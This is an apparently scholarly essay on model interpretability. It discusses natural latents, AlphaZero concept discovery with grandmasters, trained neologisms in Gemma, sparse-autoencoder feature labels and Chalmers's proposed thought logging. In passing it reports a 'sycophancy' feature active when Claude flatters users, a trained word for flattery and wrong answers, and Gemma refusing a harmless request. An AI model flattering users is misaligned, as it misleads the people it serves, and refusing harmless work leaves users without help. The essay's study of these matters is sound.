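Barton and his co-authors show how the problem arises in a small machine-readable ontology. It defines a chair as an entity that has a chair function, and a chair function as a function that belongs to a chair. The software processes only code names for these terms, so nothing in the formal definitions prevents a reader from taking them to be about tables or doors. If two terms have completely symmetrical roles in a file, its axioms don't distinguish them.

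Besides anchoring terms in ordinary language, they suggest labeling which statements define a term and which report facts. Suppose a biologist introduces the term "VH" and records that the VHs are the vertebrates with a heart and also that they are the vertebrates with a kidney. If someone finds a vertebrate with a kidney but no heart, readers could use the labels to check which statement was the definition. Quine, however, denied that a sharp line separates statements true by meaning from those true because of how the world is, and he thought ordinary language was as indeterminate as any other.

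Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask instead which concepts different minds could be certain of sharing. They start from another of Quine's points, that models with very different internal structures can make exactly the same predictions. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Their models agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each agent's latent must satisfy mediation, which means that once you know the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. A latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that you can work it out from either X₁ or X₂ alone.

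Suppose X₁ and X₂ are an applicant's bank statements for March and September. Each shows whether she has a job, which is the same in both months. Each also shows her spending, and among people with the same employment status, spending in one month is unrelated to spending in the other. Employment status is then a natural latent, because either statement reveals it and it accounts for everything the two have in common.

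Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice is guaranteed to be able to translate Bob's latent into hers, whatever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Bob's latent must contain all the information that the two statements share, so it must reveal employment status, which both statements reveal. The guarantee fails if Alice's latent is the whole March statement. That latent satisfies mediation, but Bob could have chosen the whole September statement, and nobody could reconstruct the March spending from it. If both agents use natural latents, each can translate the other's.

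Such latents don't always exist. Suppose each statement contained only a yes-or-no answer, both answers were equally common, and the two months agreed for 90% of applicants. No variable that explained the agreement could be determined with certainty from each month's answer on its own. If the March answer were the latent, someone who saw only the September answer would have about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, out of a maximum of 1. Wentworth and Lorell's results allow for small errors of this kind, but the guarantee weakens as the errors grow.

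An earlier post, *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, tried a similar idea on a standard dataset of about 150 iris flowers with four measurements each, running the same clustering algorithm twice from different starting points and comparing the resulting groups. Each run's labels carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing one run's label left about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's, so the groups mostly matched. This is a weak test of whether different minds agree, because both "minds" were the same program using the same four measurements.

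The post also argues that children must rule out almost all possible meanings of a word before they hear it. If a child's visual input consisted of a million bits, and any yes-or-no function of those bits could be the meaning of a word, the child would need about 2^1,000,000 bits of evidence to identify the right one. Yet children learn many words from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that nouns such as "teacup" name clusters of shapes, since an object's shape stays the same over time, which makes it a plausible natural latent. This explains well why linguists and children rarely take "gavagai" to mean part of a rabbit, but it doesn't show that they would be mistaken if they did, which was Quine's question.

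The work also does not answer Putnam. Alice and Bob start out agreeing about the observations and how to divide them into parts, but permuting the referents of everything, including the observations, would leave all the equations unchanged. Wentworth and Lorell study translation between minds, not what connects either mind to the world. Even the translation is not fully determined, because a variable that is 1 for people with jobs and 0 for everyone else carries the same information as one with those values swapped. Alice and Bob would still need an example or two to learn which value the word "employed" names.

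The assumption that both parties make the same predictions is a more practical worry for interpretability. Banks use models largely because they predict better than loan officers do. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the two observations, so the officer and the model could share a concept of employment while disagreeing about who will default. But in their earlier post, they admit that they don't know how to handle predictions that agree only approximately, and the 2025 paper assumes exact agreement.

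In *Toward Interoperability of Minimal Programs* (2026), Wentworth considers two good models with quite different parts. The models are nearly shortest programs for the same data, and each first produces an intermediate result, then uses it to produce the data. He argues that another nearly shortest program produces both intermediate results and then the data. If so, when two people's best models use different concepts, one good model could contain both sets. He calls the result "kind of toy" because the best programs for real data would probably not divide into self-contained steps. All this work makes it plausible that people and models share many everyday concepts, but somebody still has to check whether they share a particular one, such as "creditworthy".

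### Form and content in physics

The semantic account may also seem to attach the word "interpretable" to the wrong property. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output, and explainability as the ability to connect that interpretation with existing knowledge of the field. It summarises the distinction as one between a model's structure and its scientific content, and lists "semantics" among the keywords for explainability. Unlike Lisboa and colleagues, Gambhir and colleagues think a model can acquire either property by design or afterwards.

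One of the paper's examples comes from cosmology. Physicists use simple formulas, with parameters fitted to simulations, to describe how the density of a dark matter halo changes with distance from its centre. They know how each parameter changes the curve, so the formulas are interpretable. But they can't say why halos have this shape, so the formulas are not fully explainable. The paper argues that models which are explainable but not interpretable do not in general exist, because people have to identify some part or behaviour of a model before they can relate it to anything they know. A neural network that imitates a slow simulation comes close. Nobody can follow its workings in detail, but physicists can test it under different conditions and understand its failures in terms of the physics it imitates.

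By these definitions, the short loan rule about x₇ and x₁₉ is interpretable, but nobody can explain it without knowing what the variables represent. The thousand-condition rule about income and rent is hard to interpret, so people can explain it only in parts. On the semantic account, the second rule is interpretable and the first is not. Yet the two sides agree about what people can follow and what they can identify in each rule, so to this extent they disagree only about what "interpretable" means. Gambhir and colleagues say that their definitions match common usage in AI, which is doubtful because that usage varies so much, but they leave open whether the definitions are good.

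Other differences are more than verbal. Gambhir and colleagues hold that interpretability has nothing to do with domain knowledge, so Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if its constant G had a different value. But they also write that giving G a meaning, "the strength of gravity", helps physicists estimate how a system will behave without a detailed calculation, and count this as part of interpretability. If knowing what a symbol stands for helps people follow a formula, then form and content are not as separate as the definitions suggest. The students read Prolog rules more successfully when the rules used "father" instead of q1, which is some evidence that this knowledge does help.

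Explainability also requires more than reference. Gambhir and colleagues' example of a completely unexplainable model is a look-up table that stores the right answer for every case in the data. A bank could make one by listing its past applicants and whether each repaid. Every entry would refer to something the loan officer knows, so the table would count as interpretable under the semantic account, at least if there were no limit on length. But the table contains no general pattern, so she could learn nothing from it about the next applicant. Similarly, physicists can know what density and distance are without knowing why the halo formulas relate them as they do.

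The choice of word starts to matter when people attach consequences to it. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a program that searches for formulas and finds, in data about gravity, that the potential energy of two masses is

V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³.

Newton would have recognised everything here except the term with α. He could easily have followed the formula's form, so by their definition it would have been interpretable to him. He would still have had to decide whether the extra term was a fault in how the program measured simplicity, a reason to distrust the formula, or a sign that his own theory was incomplete. On the semantic account, the formula would not have been fully interpretable to him, because α stood for nothing in his ontology. A laboratory that rejected every model it could not fully interpret would therefore keep the formula under their definition but reject it under the semantic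 one.

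## Can a model be interpretable when people have no word for what it represents?

Newton could have pointed to the symbol α and asked what it stood for, but a neural network may use a pattern that has no symbol and matches no concept people have. The two accounts differ most about such a network. On the semantic account, nobody can fully interpret it until someone's ontology includes the pattern. On the comprehensibility account, it may be enough to teach people how the network will behave, even if they never name the pattern.

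In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised the champion Lee Sedol with move 37 of their second game. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that AlphaGo may have recognised a pattern on the board that people had not thought of. But a surprising move is weak evidence of a new concept, because a program can also find such a move by searching further ahead or by combining familiar ideas in a new way.

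### Searching a chess program for new concepts

Better evidence comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023). They published the final version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

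AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts could be accurately recovered from the network's activity. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the early layers of a different chess network encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but the deeper layers with only 50–65%. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may store familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

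Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a list of weights v, one for each unit in a layer of the network. To find the weights, they compare the line of play AlphaZero prefers in a position with a worse line it considered. They look for small weights, most of them zero, that score the network's activity higher at every step of the preferred line than at the same step of the worse one.

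Suppose three units have the values 2, 5 and 1 on the preferred line and 2, 3 and 4 on the worse one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 give scores of 5 and 3, so they separate the two lines. The weights 0, 0 and −1 also separate them, with scores of −1 and −4. Since one comparison fits many candidate concepts, the researchers also compared the preferred line with worse lines that branched off at later moves.

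They used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, and then filtered the candidate concepts twice. For the first filter, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, to see whether it improved more than it did with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

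The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each v from patterns of activity typical of AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns typical of grandmasters' games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

The novelty filter compares games and doesn't measure what players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but seldom get a chance to use it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, because a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage.

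### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers did not explain the concepts in words or label the puzzles with the concepts they illustrated. An answer was correct if it was the move AlphaZero would have played.

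| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's solutions | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, or 11 puzzles in total. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but this is hard to reconcile with their counts, which imply a standard error across the concepts of at least about 0.32. The average gain could still be more than two and a half times the standard error, but the evidence is weaker than a standard error of 0.12 would make it.

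Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have taught the grandmasters to look harder for strange moves in general, rather than teaching them the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but reply that players at this level routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. When the researchers taught earlier versions of AlphaZero, they could compare the results with training on random positions. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters, and since each grandmaster studied different concepts, no concept was tested on two people. They call the result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study.

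In a puzzle for one of the concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, so White can later sacrifice the queen. Without that advance, the sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle for this concept, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice near its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas but went from solving none of four puzzles for this concept to solving two of four.

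Schut and colleagues describe the concept as the use of tactical ideas that exploit an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes. That description would fit much good chess, and they admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They also graphed the concept's relation to others that people had already labelled and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces, but they could not say precisely what the concept was.

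### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, without words, but Hewitt and colleagues argue that understanding AI more generally will require new words. They start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and recommend naming the machines' concepts rather than forcing them into our vocabulary. People can combine a new word with others, as "houseboat" combines "house" and "boat". A new word can also keep people from assuming that a machine's concept matches a human one. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new label, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", to remind people that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet discovered.

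They consider the objection that machines' concepts will come to match ours as models improve, and reply that the gap will more likely widen once machines outperform people. Their reply assumes that machines outperform us by using different concepts rather than by using the same ones faster or more consistently. The chess study supports this assumption only tentatively.

Another objection is that our existing words are enough, because people can always combine them into longer descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues accept that any concept may have such a description, but think it would often be too cumbersome to use. This is a large concession for a paper whose title says we "can't" understand AI with our existing vocabulary. If every machine concept has a description in familiar terms, then under the semantic account the model could count as interpretable once somebody has written the descriptions,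 however long they are.

In their experiments, the researchers add a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model. Gemma represents each word as a list of numbers, and they train only the new word's list, using pairs of better and worse responses. The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves as it did before for anyone who doesn't use the new word.

Two of the new words each communicate a human concept to Gemma. One means that a response should respect a required length. Gemma never met the requirement on the test questions without this word, and met it much more often with it. The other word means that answers should be varied. When Gemma was asked to guess a number from 1 to 9 without this word, it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its expected chance of having found the right number was only about 20% even after 100 guesses. Random guessing would reach 69% after ten. The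 word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

Only the third word conveys a concept from the machine to people. Gemma scored its own responses out of 5, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" this word, Gemma scored them 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. Gemma refused a request for the opposite of a good tiramisu recipe, and refusals were often among its lowest-scoring responses. This tells people something about Gemma, but they can say it in ordinary English, so the experiment doesn't show that a new word can help people grasp a concept they lacked.

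In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) later trained seven new words for simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, in a newer Gemma model and asked the model to explain them. On average, the words moved the model's responses 92% of the way to the training examples. The model's own long descriptions, used in place of the words, moved them 83% of the way, and the first one-word synonym it suggested for each word moved them only 25%.

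The researchers had chosen concepts that they could already describe in a few words, so the poor synonyms show only that the model was bad at finding the right word, not that our single words are inadequate.

Gemma suggested an especially odd synonym, "lack", for a word the researchers had trained to produce single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, also gave much shorter answers. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works as a word for brevity with models but not with people. A person could easily learn to predict its effect, but someone who relied on its English meaning would misunderstand what it stood for in the model, even though both the word and the idea of brevity are familiar. The example also shows a limit of their test, which checks whether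 a description has the right effect on a model, not whether a person would understand it.

### How well do labels describe a model's features?

Language models already contain many patterns of activity that nobody deliberately put there. Researchers now commonly look for these patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first network's activity. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form. If x is the list of activity values, the autoencoder computes features

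h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

and rebuilds the original values as x̂ = W_D h + b_D. The W's and b's are parameters, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The philosopher David Chalmers describes the best-known example in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2024, Templeton and co-authors trained an autoencoder on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It had 34 million features, of which only around 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, though the researchers used Claude itself to interpret them.

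Features come without names, and there are too many for people to inspect, typically 16,384 to 262,144 (*DECODE*, 2026). Researchers therefore show a language model some passages that activate a feature and ask it to write a short label. They then give a model the label and some new passages, and ask which passages activate the feature. If it classifies 17 of 20 passages correctly, the label scores 0.85. This is forward simulation again, except that a language model replaces the human participant and predicts whether one feature activates instead of predicting a whole model's output.

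The score depends heavily on which passages are used. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responds to other bridges, as Chalmers notes. A label that mentions only the Golden Gate would still score well if all the passages that didn't activate the feature were about cooking. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter test. It includes passages that activate a similar feature but not the one in question, and passages sampled from the whole range of the feature's activity. Two language models each write labels and test the other's labels.

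The range of activations matters because people and models tend to describe a feature from its strongest ones. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) scores features without written labels and reports that accuracy drops sharply from the strongest activations to the weakest, except for the features with the highest accuracy. A typical feature may therefore have a clear theme only when it is strongly active.

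People can use good labels to predict when a feature will activate. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read labels for 30 features of a system that retrieves medical texts, and judged whether given passages would activate those features. Their averaged judgements were right for 27 of 30 passages, and all three errors were among the 15 passages that did activate a feature. A passage that activated its feature had a 92% chance of getting a higher rating than one that didn't (an area under the curve of 0.92). However, the 30 features were drawn from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, and averaging five experts' judgements removes some individual mistakes, so the result doesn't show how well one reader would do with an ordinary feature.

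Some features may not have a good label. *DECODE* gives the example of two features that respond to arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms, with no discernible difference between them. The label "mathematics" would be true of both, so a reader couldn't use it to tell them apart.

### Concepts, claims and goals

Even an accurate label may not name something the model represents. Chalmers discusses a "sycophancy" feature that is active when Claude flatters its users. The label may predict the feature's activity very well, but the feature may reflect a way of behaving rather than a concept Claude uses, since a person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy or even having the concept.

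Chalmers distinguishes algorithmic interpretability, which is understanding the procedure a system carries out, from representational interpretability, which is understanding what its internal states stand for. A reader of the short loan rule about x₇ and x₁₉ would understand the procedure but not what x₇ and x₁₉ stand for. Similarly, a researcher might trace every step from AlphaZero's network activity to a move and still not know what any of that activity represented.

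He reports that most theories explain what a mental state represents in terms of information, use or both. On an information theory, a state represents what it reliably correlates with, and on a use theory, it represents what the system uses it to deal with. Label tests measure only the correlation. Amplifying a feature and observing the effect on the model is closer to a test of use. The bridge feature does well on both tests, since it responds to the bridge and amplifying it makes Claude talk about the bridge.

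Chalmers also argues that knowing a system's concepts isn't enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know that it represents a whole proposition, such as that members of some group are often refused loans, we may not know whether it treats the proposition as a fact about the world or as a goal. Propositional interpretability therefore aims to identify both the proposition and the system's attitude to it, such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence. Chalmers uses these terms broadly, without implying that the system has a mind.

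The semantic account, as reconstructed earlier, considers symbols one at a time, so it would miss these differences. A loan officer could know what every active feature stood for without knowing the system's goal.

Chalmers proposes thought logging, in which a second system would record a model's most relevant propositional attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. No existing method comes close to producing a full log. Kenneth Li and co-authors trained a network to play the board game Othello and read from its internal activity which squares it represented as black or white. When they altered the relevant activity, the network played as though the board had changed. But this method finds only propositions that researchers have thought of in advance. Sparse autoencoders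 can find unexpected features, but these mostly correspond to concepts rather than whole propositions.

Chalmers allows that a system may have attitudes to propositions our language can't express, and suggests we might need new notation to record them, even if imperfectly. Suppose AlphaZero's log contained the judgement "concept 7 applies here". Researchers could see every time the judgement occurred, but they couldn't learn from the notation what AlphaZero had judged.

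### What each account would count as success

Under Miller's definition, a grandmaster can partly understand AlphaZero's decision without learning any new concept. One grandmaster gave a contrastive explanation of a surprising queen move in ordinary chess terms, saying that it stopped an enemy knight from reaching a good square and protected a pawn. The definition in Lisboa and colleagues' article is harder to meet, because the experts would have to understand AlphaZero's process easily. Even after seeing the solutions, a grandmaster called one idea "hard to spot".

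The higher scores on new puzzles would count as success under a performance test. The study comes close to meeting Michie's ultra-strong criterion, since the program apparently taught people something they could apply. But Michie also required a symbolic description, which is missing here.

By contrast, the semantic account's second condition requires only that the subject's ontology include the thing a symbol stands for, whether or not the subject has a word for it. An English speaker can recognise the cosy friendliness that the Dutch call *gezelligheid* before learning what it is called. If the grandmasters learned to recognise AlphaZero's pattern, their ontologies grew, and they could give the pattern a name. But the study doesn't show whether this happened, because the grandmasters had to find the best move in each position, which they could have done without noticing that several puzzles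 shared a pattern. A better test would be to mix new positions for one concept with positions for others, and ask the grandmasters to pick out the ones that belong together.

Inventing a name for what a model represents would not be enough to make the model interpretable. Researchers could let "F12" stand for whatever activates the twelfth feature of a network, and everyone would then know, in a sense, what "F12" stood for. If that were enough, researchers could make any network interpretable by numbering its features. To avoid this, defenders of the semantic account could require people to recognise new examples of what a term stands for without consulting the network, as a loan officer can recognise income without running the bank's model. In practice, this requirement would test whether people comprehend a single term.

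The two accounts could still disagree about features like the pair that divides up mathematical terms arbitrarily. A person could memorise the terms that activate one of them and predict its activity in any new passage. Judged by performance, she would comprehend the feature. On the semantic account, she would only know a list of words, not a concept that the list stood for, and if the division really is arbitrary, there would be no such concept to find.
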